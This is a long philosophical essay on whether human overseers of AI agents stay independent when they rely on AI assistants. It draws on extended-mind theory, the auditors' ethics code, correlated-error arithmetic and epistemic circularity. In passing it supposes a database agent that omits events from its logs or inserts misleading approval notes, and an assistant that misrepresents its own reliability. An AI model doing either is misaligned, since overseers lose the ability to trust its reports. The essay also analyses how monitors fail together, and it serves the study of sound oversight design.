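*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes how a person and an AI system can sustain a false belief together. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks talking to "Sarai", a companion on the chatbot app Replika. He told it that he was a trained assassin of the Sith, the villains of the *Star Wars* films, and that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai told him he was well trained and that the plan was viable. He went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

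Osler calls this a *distributed delusion*, a false belief that spans the person and the AI and develops through their exchange. Sometimes the AI introduces the error, for example by misremembering something a person relies on it to remember. In Chail's case the error was his own, and the chatbot affirmed it and helped him build on it. Osler thinks chatbots are especially good at this because they are tools for thinking that also seem like another person, whose agreement feels like confirmation. She is interpreting one man's history. Chail had a clinical diagnosis of delusional thinking, and nobody knows what he would have done without the app.

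Still, it is fairly clear why Sarai's agreement was worthless as a check. Sarai's only information about his training was what he had typed. This is like a ship's navigator calculating the third bearing from the first two instead of measuring it. The three lines would always meet at a point, so they could never reveal an error. Osler contrasts this with long-married couples, who can correct each other's memories because both of them were there.

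Osler treats distribution as a matter of degree and measures it with Heersmink's dimensions. Otto's notebook is highly integrated, while a metro map that a visitor uses for a few days is much less so. This weakens the argument that nobody stands outside the system. If a metro map belongs to its user's thinking to a small degree, then the logs belong to the evaluator's thinking too, even when she reads them on paper. Belonging to the same system is then too common to ruin oversight by itself.

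The degree of integration isn't a reliable guide either, because Heersmink's dimensions measure how closely a person and a tool work together, not where the tool gets its information. Two evaluators could use their assistants equally often and trust them equally, while one assistant reads only what the database agent wrote and the other also reads the payment system's own access records. Only the second evaluator has a chance of noticing that the agent left something out of its logs.

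A navigator can check a ship's position by plotting three bearings and seeing whether the lines nearly meet at a point. Suppose an observer wants the ship to run aground. If he reports only one of the bearings, a large lie will show because the lines will form a large triangle. If he reports two, he can make all three lines meet at any point along the one honest line. If he reports all three, he can make them meet anywhere on the chart. Similarly, an evaluator may have the agent's logs, the assistant's summary of the logs and the company's explanation, which is also based on the logs. These may agree perfectly, but the agent in effect supplied all three.

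In *The socially extended mind*, Gallagher (2013) argues that a court's judgment comes from a system that includes the judge, other people, the body of law and the rules of evidence. He also rejects Clark's condition that a person must accept a tool's output more or less automatically for the tool to count as part of their thinking. Critical reflection, he writes, is "simply more cognition", so adding it can't stop a process from counting as thinking. If he is right, overseers who question their AI assistants' output are still thinking with them, but this need not be a problem. An appeal court belongs to the same legal system as the trial court, and it can still overturn a verdict because it has different judges and the law gives them that power.

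### Whether a person still oversees anything

Someone could accept that checks can work inside a single thinking system and still object that this leaves no overseer to make the judgments. If only the whole system thinks, then "the evaluator judged that the agent kept to its permissions" is a figure of speech, like crediting a jury's verdict to the foreman who reads it out.

Distributed cognition allows a system to have one centre, several or none, but leaves open what its members do. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) explains that it differs from the extended-mind view in its level of analysis and doesn't pick out a separate kind of thinking. Hutchins makes no special commitment about what happens inside individuals, except that it is part of a larger computation. A part of a system can also be a mechanism itself. The heart is part of the circulatory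 system, and explaining how blood circulates requires explaining what the heart does. Likewise, a navigation team catches a misread bearing because the plotter understands what the number means, so an explanation that mentioned only the team would leave out why it caught the error.

The objection that the plotter needn't be human is harder to answer. None of the four conditions for catching errors requires a person. Software with access to the bearings, some expectation about them, spare capacity and a different way of representing them could do the plotter's checking, and in principle the evaluator's too. A company could build a system in which one AI model does the work, another reviews it from separate records and a third can shut it down. This arrangement might catch more errors than most human reviewers do, and it is enough for someone who cares only about errors.

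A system's checks on itself aren't enough for human oversight as Gaube and colleagues define it or as Article 14 requires it, because both give the job to people. There are at least two replies to a critic who may say that this only restates the definition and that the law should ask for whatever works best. First, everyone on the ship presumably wanted to avoid the rocks, so the team's checks only had to deal with honest mistakes, whereas three AI models with much the same training might not share an aim that anyone would endorse. Second, a system can check very reliably that the database agent stays within its permissions without including anyone whose job is to ask whether the permissions are right.

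This is also a matter of degree, and one of Gallagher's examples shows how a person's share can shrink. A woman called Alexis has to judge whether someone's claim is legitimate. In the first version, she weighs the evidence by her own sense of fairness. In the second, experts tell her which questions to consider. In the third, they also give her the possible answers and the rules for choosing between them. Gallagher argues that the thinking is distributed in all three versions, since even in the first someone else supplies the evidence and the task. For oversight, though, the differences matter more. In the third version, Alexis can still apply the rules well or badly, but she is poorly placed to notice if the experts left out a question.

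The evaluator can be in any of these positions with the same assistant. If she decides what counts as a breach and asks for the relevant sessions, the assistant works on her question. If the assistant proposes the definition, sorts the sessions and drafts the options for her finding, she does what Alexis does in the last version, although she is still officially the overseer.

The evaluator also needs someone to act on what she finds. On the ship, the plot goes to an officer who can change course before the next fix. If the evaluator's report goes to a company that is free to ignore it, she may catch the error and still be unable to stop the agent from repeating it. Hutchins writes that the crew are parts of a computation "who cannot be described entirely in computational terms", because rank and relationships affect who speaks to whom and how. A junior observer may see that the captain is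 wrong and keep quiet. Software would not keep quiet because of rank, but it has no authority to insist on a correction unless the people in charge give it some.

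## What independence requires

If a check can work inside the system it checks, premise 1 of the overlap argument needs another look. It holds that oversight is independent only if the overseer is separate from the target. Few people would object to that on first reading, but "independent" has several meanings, and the premise is much more plausible on some than on others. The evaluator who reviews the database agent might want any of these:

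- **Distinctness.** She and the agent are two individuals.
- **Freedom from influence.** The agent can't steer her judgement. She lacks this if the agent writes "access approved by security" in its own logs and her assistant repeats it as a fact.
- **Error independence.** She doesn't tend to fail on the same cases as the agent.
- **Freedom from the developer.** The company that built the agent has no hold over her through money, career prospects or control of her tools.
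- **Authority.** She can reach an unwelcome finding and make it count.

Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. An evaluator may be a separate person whom the agent does nothing to steer, but still have a reason to go easy on it because she hopes its developer will hire her. A colleague with no such hopes may have learned what a breach looks like from the same manual the developer used. Another may judge every session correctly but need approval for each finding from a manager who never approves bad news. Gaube and colleagues point out that to intervene, people must understand that something needs doing and have the control to do it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

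Premise 1 is trivially true of distinctness, but distinctness alone is worth little, since the chief executive of the company that built the agent is also distinct from it. People want an independent overseer for the other four properties, and it is not obvious that an overseer who shares a part with the target would lose any of them.

### The auditors' version

Companies pay the accountants who audit them, so the accounting profession has had to define independence in some detail. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code on the subject, which ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) reproduces for ACCA members.

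The code defines two kinds of independence. *Independence of mind* is the state of mind that lets someone reach a conclusion "without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgment". *Independence in appearance* means avoiding anything that would probably lead a reasonable, well-informed outsider to doubt that person's integrity, objectivity or scepticism. According to *Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, auditors need both because an impartial observer also has to be able to see that they are independent.

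The definition of independence of mind rules out only influences that *compromise* judgement. A client's invoices should influence an auditor, and one can reasonably argue that an overseer who reads the target's logs need not lose independence either. The definition leaves open which influences compromise judgement, but the code lists five kinds of threat: self-interest, advocacy (promoting the client's position), familiarity, intimidation and self-review. The *self-review threat* is the danger that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment made" by herself or by someone else in her firm when she relies on it for her current work.

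The self-review threat can arise between two people in the same firm, whose minds are separate on almost any theory. So sharing no parts isn't enough for independence in the code's sense, and it isn't strictly necessary either. A partner who has led an audit must wait two years before serving as its quality reviewer. She still has more or less the same mind as when she made the judgements that may lie behind the accounts she reviews. The rule rests on the idea that time away can make a self-review threat small enough to accept.

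The code treats all the threats this way. An accountant first works out how serious a threat is. If it is above an acceptable level, she must remove its cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. A threat is at an acceptable level if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would probably still conclude that she was complying. On this model, independence comes in degrees, and someone has to set the threshold. This fits the weak conclusion of the overlap argument, that an overseer who thinks with AI tools is only less independent, much better than it fits the strong one.

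The auditors' model handles AI tools less well. It lists automation bias among the biases accountants should look out for, and it treats undue reliance on technology as a failure of objectivity. Before relying on a tool's output, an accountant must decide whether the tool suits the purpose. She should consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested it for that purpose and whether she or an expert can explain it. The list of considerations does not include whether the tool has the same origin as what she is auditing.

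The code's rules on business relationships come closest to covering an auditor's use of a client's AI. Licensing a product from a client can create a close business relationship, which the code forbids unless it is insignificant. But buying or licensing technology from a client in the normal course of business, at arm's length, does not usually create a threat to independence. That is reasonable for payroll software. However, if the client makes the AI system under review, and the auditor uses its sister model to review it, a fair price does not reduce the main danger.

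The deeper limitation is that independence of mind concerns an overseer's attitude, so she can have it and still share a blind spot with the AI she oversees. She may be impartial, sceptical and unwilling to take bribes, and still fail to recognise that a column labelled "ref_4" contains card numbers.

### Counting the faults that escape

This invented example shows how much error independence helps. Suppose the database agent has committed 100 faults. The evaluator would miss 40 if she read all the logs herself, and the assistant would miss 10. If the assistant instead shared a blind spot with the agent, it would miss 50. The table gives the number of faults that nobody catches.

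| How the evaluator works | Assistant misses 10 | Assistant misses 50 |
|---|---|---|
| She sees only what the assistant flags, and confirms every flag | 10 | 50 |
| She also inspects everything herself, and her errors are independent of the assistant's | 4 | 20 |

In the bottom row, a fault counts as caught if either she or the assistant finds it. She misses 40% of faults in general, so if 10 get past the assistant, she misses 4 of them, and if 50 do, she misses 20.

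An evaluator who only confirms the good assistant's flags misses 10 faults, while a fully independent evaluator with no assistant misses 40. So it can be right to give up independence for accuracy, and METR's investigators faced a similar choice. If the assistant shares the blind spot, she misses 50 and would do better without it. But she can't tell from the flags which assistant she has, because either one shows her only real faults.

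Her errors also have to stay independent of the assistant's. Suppose she inspects everything but reads the assistant's verdicts first, and half the time it reports no fault, she accepts that without looking properly. Of the 50 faults it missed, she accepts 25 this way and misses 10 of the other 25. That lets 35 escape instead of 20, although her working hours may look much the same. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a procedure that does this, in which a person and an AI assess each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. In tests on six datasets, it did better than people alone, and at lower cost.

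That procedure doesn't necessarily catch the most faults. With the good assistant, the evaluator and the assistant would disagree about 42 of the 100. If the second person also missed 40% of those, about 17 more faults would slip through, for a total of 21 instead of 4. Someone looking at a specific accusation would probably miss fewer than that, and the procedure also throws out false alarms, which the table doesn't show. But an employer that wants a person to approve every decision can end up letting more faults through.

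Now suppose that the assistant is part of the evaluator's mind. The table's top row would then read "she missed 50 faults, partly by means of the assistant" instead of "the assistant missed 50 faults and she didn't notice", but 50 faults escape either way. The calculation in the bottom row also still holds, even if that row no longer describes two inspectors, because it requires only two ways of looking that fail on different cases, and one person can have both.

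Error dependence is therefore the same wherever one draws the boundary of the mind. An extended-mind theorist and an embedded-mind theorist examining the same office would record the same four numbers.

### How to tell whether two checkers fail together

Ghanem, a computer scientist who studies AI systems that write, defend and attack software, argues that independence is a property of a *pair*. The same reviewer can be independent of one AI system and not of another, so asking whether the evaluator is independent, full stop, is a bit like asking whether she is taller. He borrows a formula from research on software reliability. Let *b* be the chance that the system commits a fault in a given kind of situation, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it there. If chance alone links their failures within any one kind of situation, then:

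P(a fault escapes) = average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors in the same situations where the system tends to make them. Multiplying the two averages, as Ghanem says verification standards implicitly do, leaves the covariance out.

In an invented example, an agent runs 10,000 sessions, half with clearly labelled tables and half with column names like "ref_4". The agent commits a breach in 2% of the clear sessions and 18% of the obscure ones, and the overseer's assistant misses 2% of the clear breaches and 18% of the obscure ones. Each has an average failure rate of 10% across the two halves, so the expected number of escaped breaches would be 100 if their failures were independent. Instead, 2 escape from the clear half and 162 from the obscure half, 164 in total. The extra 64 come from the covariance between the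 two failure rates. This can happen even if the agent and the assistant are different models from different developers, because some columns are hard for both to interpret.

According to Ghanem, shared training should make the problem worse, because a model that tends to produce a flawed pattern will also tend not to flag it. He proposes measuring the effect by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the system's own faults by the rate at which it misses faults that someone planted independently. If the assistant in the table misses 50% of the agent's own faults and 10% of planted ones, the ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the assistant and the agent are independent.

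This exposes a weakness in testing the assistant by planting twenty known breaches in the logs. The assistant would find about eighteen and look excellent, but it would still miss half the real ones. The test measures only the denominator of the ratio. To measure the numerator, somebody has to find the agent's own faults without the assistant, perhaps by reading a few hundred sessions by hand. The ratio can also differ between kinds of fault, so a reassuring overall figure may hide a bad one for a particular kind.

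Ghanem reports no experiment of his own, and he calls it a hypothesis that AI systems from one source fail together when they build, defend and test. There is more evidence about AI judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when one model graded others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

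An earlier paper suggests buying the assistant from a different company. That is still decent advice, but later work makes it look less effective. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared errors on several sets of human preferences and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two papers don't strictly conflict, because they measured different things. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Its data can't show whether the cause was shared training, over-literal reading or something else.

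Organisational separation is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Ghanem notes that the engineering standard IEEE 1012 defines independent verification as technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organisations could meet all three conditions while licensing the same AI model.

People also share errors. In a well-known experiment that Ghanem cites, Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs that people had written independently to one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. But the evaluator only has to fail differently from the agent, not from other people, and there is some reason to think she does. Ghanem points to images altered to fool AI classifiers, which measurably affect people only under severe time pressure, and then much less than they affect the classifiers. That advantage helps little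 if she spends her day reading the assistant's summaries.

### Who can change the assistant

Defenders of the extended mind can accept this arithmetic and still say that it leaves out how the evaluator ended up in the top row. An evaluator who confirms every flag and reads nothing else comes close to meeting Clark's second condition, near-automatic endorsement. So the attitude that helps make a tool part of her mind also makes her judgments depend on its errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) supports the second half of this claim, calling automatic endorsement the main way teams of people and AI fail. It concludes that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended".

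The reply is correct, but it doesn't successfully defend premise 1. Endorsement makes her depend on the *assistant*, and how much that matters depends on its errors. In the table, confirming flags instead of inspecting everything makes her miss 6 more faults with the good assistant and 30 more with the one that shares the blind spot. The embedded theorist can explain both results equally well, because automatic trust in an outside tool has the same effects.

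According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark now recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep people's own thinking from degrading when they hand some of it over to AI. An overseer could then test her assistant thoroughly and measure Ghanem's ratio before trusting it without checking every answer. This would let the assistant be both part of her mind and a responsible choice, as long as she is still using the same tool she tested.

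That may not last, since the assistant's developer can replace the underlying model without asking her. Suppose an update turns the assistant that misses 10 faults into one that misses 50. An evaluator who sees only flags would see their number drop from 90 to 50 and naturally conclude that the database agent had improved, when in fact the assistant had become worse at finding faults.

If the assistant is part of the evaluator's mind, as an extended mind theorist may argue, an update to the assistant changes how she thinks. If the assistant's developer also built the agent she is evaluating, the company under review can alter the mind of its reviewer. She would then lack independence from the developer in a serious way, even if she owned no shares in it, took no money from it and disliked its staff. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, a developer might train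 its models to be less suspicious of routine database work because customers complained about false alarms.

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that if someone relies on an AI system to think, cutting off or altering it can infringe her *cognitive liberty*, the right to control her own thinking without interference. They say that whoever does so owes a justification in proportion to the disruption. The paper is about ordinary users, not overseers, and is particularly concerned with people whom institutions dismiss as deluded for having long, involved exchanges with AI. It mentions that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users.

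Bye and Kuhlmann say that this holds even if the system only scaffolds the evaluator's thinking and isn't part of it, so an embedded theorist can make the same complaint. The extended view may strengthen the complaint, and under some definitions the complaint may depend on that view. *AI as IA* (2025) defines cognitive liberty more narrowly, as freedom from unwanted interference with one's *neural* processes. Installing a new model in a distant data centre doesn't obviously do that, although the same work counts hackers taking control of a person's AI devices as a possible violation.

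Cognitive liberty protects the evaluator, so it is a poor guide to oversight, which protects everyone else. An evaluator might welcome an update that blinds her assistant to the agent's faults. Nobody would have violated her liberty, but the public would still have lost a check. She might also have grown attached to an assistant that consistently excuses the agent. Her employer should then take it away, even though she would have a liberty complaint.

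An overseer needs control over when the tool changes and a chance to test it again when it does. Both frameworks already include similar requirements. The accountants' code lists a firm's oversight of the "updating or upgrading" of a technology as something to consider before relying on it. Ghanem wants the ratio measured again after every change of model, and wants only people to decide whether to replace a model. An evaluator could insist on a fixed version for the length of a review and rerun a few old cases whenever the version changes. She could also use a model that her employer has downloaded, as Hugging Face's staff did, since the developer can't alter a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

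These measures would make just as much sense for a tool that nobody considers part of her mind. The extended view makes the developer's power more disturbing, but that power is the ability to change her findings without her knowledge, which doesn't depend on where her mind ends.

### Testing your own eyes

The strong conclusion was that independent human oversight is an incoherent idea. Suppose we grant that the evaluator, the assistant and the agent are all parts of one mind. Oversight would then be a form of self-examination, and the strong conclusion would follow only if self-examination were uninformative, like measuring a ruler against itself.

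A person can find errors in her senses using only those senses. Someone who sees a stick bend where it enters the water can run a finger along it and find that it is straight. The test is informative because water bends light but doesn't change what her fingers feel. She can even use her eyes to find a fault in them. If she closes the left one, stares at a cross on a sheet of paper and moves the sheet slowly back and forth, a dot about 8 centimetres to the right of the cross will vanish at a distance of roughly 30 centimetres. At that distance, light from the dot falls where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. She had probably never noticed the gap, since the other eye usually covers it.

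Self-examination can also fail. Diabetes, for example, can damage both the retina and the nerves in the fingertips. A person with both kinds of damage might misread a worn coin by eye, check it with her thumb, and get the same wrong answer. Her touch has started to fail on the same cases as her sight, though it is no more a part of her than it was before the illness.

Language models allow a rough comparison between checking one's own work and having an outsider check it. In one test in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge had to choose the better of two versions of an answer, where the better version had benefited from a user's feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small model, chose correctly 67.6% of the time when judging its own work, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger outside model, chose correctly 80.8% of the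 time on the same cases. For a larger model, the self-judging and outside-judging scores were nearly equal, at 54.4% and 54.6%. The paper attributes this to the outside judge being only slightly more capable than the model it was judging.

The information an examiner has can matter more than who the examiner is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) notes that language models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without dependable outside feedback. It also describes a model judging an answer that another system had written from three retrieved passages. The judge flagged an error that people had already marked in the answer, but only once it could see the passages too. The judge was the same model throughout, and had lacked only something to compare the answer with. This counts against the idea that a check fails because of what is doing the checking, although it is only one example.

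A defender of the strong conclusion could reply that self-examination, even when useful, isn't independent. That is true by definition if "independent" means distinct. But two parts of one mind can have independent errors, as sight and touch do when a stick half in water looks bent but feels straight. Freedom from the developer depends on contracts and on who controls the software, and authority depends on what the evaluator's employer and the law allow her to do. All three kinds of independence would still be logically possible if the evaluator, the assistant and the agent turned out to share a mind, though some would be much harder to secure.

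Her other argument for the strong conclusion, that minds have no definite boundaries and so "separate" never has a settled meaning, also fails. Vague boundaries make some cases disputed, but not all of them. Nobody can say exactly where Mont Blanc ends, but Geneva is clearly not on it. Likewise, the evaluator with her assistant may be a disputed case, but the evaluator who reads printed logs with a pencil is not.

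Premise 1 is false of most of the things that make independence worth having, so the incoherence claim fails too. The remaining claim is that overseers can lose some of their independence, and even a partial loss can be serious. If the assistant, the agent and the evaluator are all prone to missing the same kind of fault, her review is about as useful as no review for faults of that kind, however well she does on everything else.

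In one respect, the comparison with touch makes the evaluator's position look stronger than it is. Small children learn that touch is a reliable guide to shape by handling thousands of objects that they also see, drop and put in their mouths. An evaluator, by contrast, may have learned much of what she knows about her assistant's reliability through the assistant itself.

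## Checking a tool by means of the tool

Using a source to establish its own reliability is circular reasoning, which philosophers call *epistemic circularity*. *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification* (Sosna, 2021) gives examples such as reading an old thermometer to find out whether it works, or asking a suspected liar whether he is truthful. An evaluator may test her AI assistant this way by accident if it summarises her old cases, repeats its own spot checks and drafts the memo on its own performance.

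Circularity also bears on whether the assistant is part of her mind. *Extended circularity* (2018) defends Carter and Kallestrup's extra integration condition, which excludes tools that a person has endorsed only through circular reasoning. The argument starts with a man with a thermometer in his head.

### The thermometer in the head

If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, it ought to give him knowledge, as Inga's memory does for her. Carter and Kallestrup treat this as a test the extended view has to pass. To show what could go wrong, they borrow a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A man called TrueTemp has a device in his head that measures the temperature around him and always gives him accurate beliefs about it. He doesn't know the device is there and just finds himself thinking, for example, that it is 28 degrees.

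Lehrer aimed the case at simple *reliabilism*, the view that a true belief is knowledge as long as a reliable process produced it. TrueTemp's beliefs meet that standard, yet many philosophers share the intuition that he doesn't know the temperature. Carter and Kallestrup's explanation is that he deserves no credit for being right, because the device measures the temperature and he only repeats the result.

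This case is awkward for Clark's three conditions because the device meets them all. It is always available, its results are easy to access, and TrueTemp accepts them automatically. But he has never formed a view on whether their source is reliable. So Carter and Kallestrup add a fourth condition, and tighten it each time they find a way to meet it that leaves the person no better off.

1. *The person must endorse the tool as reliable.* TrueTemp fails, since he only accepts its results one by one.
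2. *She must endorse it by a reliable method.* Suppose TrueTemp learns about the device and decides that it is reliable because a fortune cookie told him so. He still doesn't know the temperature.
3. *Her method must not be circular.* Suppose you are relying on a book about Rome for three facts, and you come across a sentence in it saying that everything in the book is reliable. The three facts are no better supported than before.
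4. *The endorsement must be rational from her own point of view.* This last addition comes out of their discussion of testimony.

An obvious objection is that Inga never endorsed her memory either, and small children remember plenty without endorsing theirs. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that the conditions could apply only to outside resources, or that a resource might need to meet only enough of them. They also suggest dropping the endorsement condition for an outside resource that replaces something people naturally have. That last suggestion seems to exempt Otto's notebook too, since it replaces memory, and this would remove their puzzle about him. It wouldn't exempt the evaluator's assistant, because people have no natural ability to read 4,000 sessions overnight.

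### Otto's dilemma

Otto now has to endorse his notebook as reliable, and he can base that endorsement only on his own memory or on the notebook. His memory is failing, so an endorsement that rests on it is not much better than the fortune cookie's, and he will soon forget it anyway. If he looks in the notebook to see whether it is reliable and finds that it is, he is in the same position as the person reading about Rome.

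He could try to gather evidence by writing something down on Monday and checking on Tuesday whether the note still matches what he wrote. But to check, he would have to remember what he wrote, and he can't.

Carter and Kallestrup consider two replies on Otto's behalf. The first is that someone else could tell him that the notebook is reliable. Suppose a friend with an excellent memory finds this out for herself and tells him. Carter and Kallestrup agree that this would be a reliable and non-circular endorsement. But Otto will forget it unless he writes it down, and if he does, he will later be consulting the notebook to learn that the notebook is reliable.

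They also doubt that being told is enough. TrueTemp ought to be suspicious if a trustworthy person told him he could sense the exact temperature, since he knows of nobody else who can. Believing it would be irrational given his other beliefs, even though it is true and the informant is reliable. They therefore add the fourth requirement. To meet it, Otto would need to understand what makes the notebook reliable and adjust his other beliefs to fit, which would also require his memory.

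The objection to Otto writing down that a friend checked his notebook seems a little harsh. Such a note differs from a printed preface that reads "This notebook is reliable" because it records a check that really happened, as an inspector's sticker on a petrol pump does. Still, Otto can't tell a genuine note from a forged one without trusting the notebook, whereas someone with a working memory can ask the friend.

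The second reply is that some circular arguments are harmless. The philosopher Michael Bergmann holds that epistemic circularity is malignant only in a "questioned context", where someone offers the argument to settle a doubt about its conclusion. A person who doubts the notebook also doubts everything in it, so she can't use its contents to remove her doubt. But if nobody doubts the notebook, citing its track record may just make explicit what its owner is already committed to.

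Carter and Kallestrup answer that this would still leave Otto without a rational endorsement. They also think the track record can't give him knowledge that the notebook is reliable. If he starts with no opinion about its reliability, he can't accept the entries in the record without already accepting that the notebook is reliable.

Even if Bergmann is right, his distinction does little to help overseers, because oversight exists to address someone's doubts and so is nearly always a questioned context. An evaluator may have no doubts about her assistant, but her finding is for people who do, such as the public, a court, or a competitor who thinks the database agent broke the rules.

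Carter and Kallestrup call their result a puzzle that defenders of extended cognition have to solve. They don't claim to have shown that extended cognition is false, or that no theory of knowledge could accommodate it. They hold that their conditions apply to every case of extended memory, though they work through only Otto's in detail.

### Whether the evaluator is in Otto's position

Otto is stuck because he would need his memory to check the notebook, and he relies on the notebook because he lost that memory. The evaluator's memory is fine. Carter and Kallestrup anticipate this point and say that people with sound memories must meet the same conditions but have more resources for doing so. So the evaluator must still meet the conditions, but she is able to.

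Her shortage of time is easier to get around than Otto's shortage of memory. She can't read 4,000 sessions, but she can read 100 chosen at random and learn something about the rest. Otto can't check his entries this way because he can't remember a random 100 of them.

In one respect, the evaluator's assistant is harder to check than Otto's notebook. Carter and Kallestrup call the notebook *conditionally* reliable at best, meaning it returns true beliefs if Otto put true beliefs in. To test it, someone only has to compare what went in with what came out. The assistant produces claims that the evaluator never held, so only someone who knows what is in the logs can test it.

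She can also drift towards Otto's position. METR's investigators had transcripts too long for them to read even a small sample in full. An evaluator who has never read logs without an assistant has no earlier skill to fall back on. If she uses the assistant to search her employer's archive of test results, asking how the assistant did last year is very like Otto looking up what his friend told him.

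If Carter and Kallestrup are right, premise 3 of the overlap argument is false of an evaluator who has only ever checked her assistant by using the assistant itself. She hasn't endorsed it in the right way, so it isn't part of her mind. The premise would be true of an evaluator who tested her assistant properly and then came to trust it. So the argument would apply to the evaluator with decent grounds for her trust but not to the one with none, even though the second evaluator's findings are the ones people should worry about.

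### Ten days of a fuel gauge

In the notebook example, Otto's bad memory interferes with every test. Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne and her fuel gauge does not have this problem.

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) describes Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she has no reason to think so and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She compares this belief with the reading and concludes that the reading was correct. The next day the gauge reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she believes the gauge has a perfect record and infers that it is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*.

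Her procedure is flawed because it counts every possible reading in the gauge's favour. A gauge stuck on "full" would have had the same perfect record, and she could have known the result before she started.

Nobody in the story doubts the gauge. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* points out, Roxanne just doesn't know whether it is reliable. So we can't fully explain what is wrong with circular arguments by saying that they fail to persuade people who have doubts.

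Roxanne's mistake came on the first day, when she believed that the tank was full without any reason to trust the gauge. Barnett argues that she can't have gone wrong at the end, when she generalised from ten days. A useless gauge that picks at random among five readings has a (1/5)<sup>10</sup> chance of being right ten days running, or about one in ten million. So if Roxanne were entitled to believe that all ten readings were correct, she would be entitled to conclude that the gauge is reliable.

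Barnett contrasts bootstrapping with *self-verification*, which means asking a source directly about its own reliability. For example, Raymond is visiting an island where everyone is a knight, a knave or a fool. Knights always answer questions correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes, and Raymond believes him.

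Raymond's procedure, unlike Roxanne's, could have given a negative result. If he already knows that the stranger is either a knight or a fool, a "no" would prove that the stranger is a fool, since a knight would never say it. A "yes" is therefore some evidence that the stranger is a knight. But it is no evidence if the stranger is just as likely to be a knave as a knight, because a knave would say yes too. An assistant that set out to deceive the evaluator would presumably also describe itself as reliable.

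Barnett thinks someone is justified in believing what a source tells her only if she already has reason to think it reliable, whatever the subject. On his view, Raymond shouldn't believe the stranger about being a knight or about the weather. Many people would say that Roxanne and Raymond make a special mistake by consulting a source about itself, but Barnett thinks it is the same mistake as trusting a source about anything else without reason to think it reliable.

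He qualifies this slightly. Suppose the island has 100 knights, 100 fools and no knaves, and Raymond asks each of them whether he is a knight. All the knights and about 50 of the fools say yes, so 100 of the roughly 150 who say yes are telling the truth, or two in three. If Raymond instead asks each of them whether some other islander is a knight, and that islander is as likely to be a knight as a fool, about 50 knights say yes, all correctly, and about 50 fools say yes, half of them correctly. About 75 of the roughly 100 who say yes are then right, or three in four.

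People's claims about themselves are a little less credible here than their claims about others, because a fool who is wrong about himself always overrates himself, while a fool who is wrong about someone else may overrate or underrate them. Barnett treats this as a statistical complication that varies with the mix of sources, not as a sign that circular reasoning is itself defective.

The evaluator would probably think it silly to ask the assistant whether it is reliable and take its word for it. If Barnett's thesis is right, and she has no other grounds for trusting the assistant, taking its word that session 2,417 was clean is about as silly. She can't set aside the question of its reliability while she works on the finding, because 3,969 of her sessions depend on the answer.

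### The evaluator's track record

Suppose she decides to look into it. She takes 200 sessions from earlier reviews and asks the assistant to read each one again and say whether its original verdict was right. It stands by 196 of them. Melchior (2020), in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, sets out Roxanne's reasoning as numbered steps, and the evaluator's has the same form:

1. The assistant's original verdict on the first session was "no breach". (She reads the verdict.)
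2. **There was no breach in the first session.** (The assistant's second reading.)
3. So the original verdict on the first session was correct. (From 1 and 2.)
4. The same reasoning shows that 195 more verdicts were correct and four were wrong.
5. So the assistant is right about 98% of the time. (Generalising from 200 sessions.)

The argument fails at step 2. She can see the verdict in step 1, step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and 200 sessions is a respectable sample. But her only reason to believe step 2 is that the assistant reported it, and that is a good reason only if the assistant is reliable, which is what she is trying to find out. Carter and Kallestrup locate the failure in Otto's version at a similar point, where he concludes that the notebook has preserved a truth because he wrote something down and later read and accepted it. Bondy's *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure*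 describes the general problem as a failure of transmission, in which the premises of an epistemically circular argument don't pass their justification on to the conclusion.

The 98% figure does measure how often the assistant agrees with itself, but that can mislead an evaluator about which assistant to trust. Suppose two assistants each read the same 100 real faults twice. The first misses 10% on each reading through random slips, so its two readings will disagree on about 18 faults. The second misses 50 because it shares a blind spot with the database agent, and it misses the same 50 every time, so its readings never disagree. An evaluator who judged by self-agreement would choose the second assistant.

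*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* accepts that "foolish and dogmatic" bootstrapping is bad, but argues that when a witness has given a rich body of testimony, using it critically to judge the witness can be harmless. That seems right about evidence that counts against the witness. Unlike Roxanne's procedure, a critical reading of the assistant's testimony can reveal errors. If the assistant cites a log line that contradicts its own summary, or gives two incompatible accounts of one session, the evaluator learns that something is wrong without an independent check.

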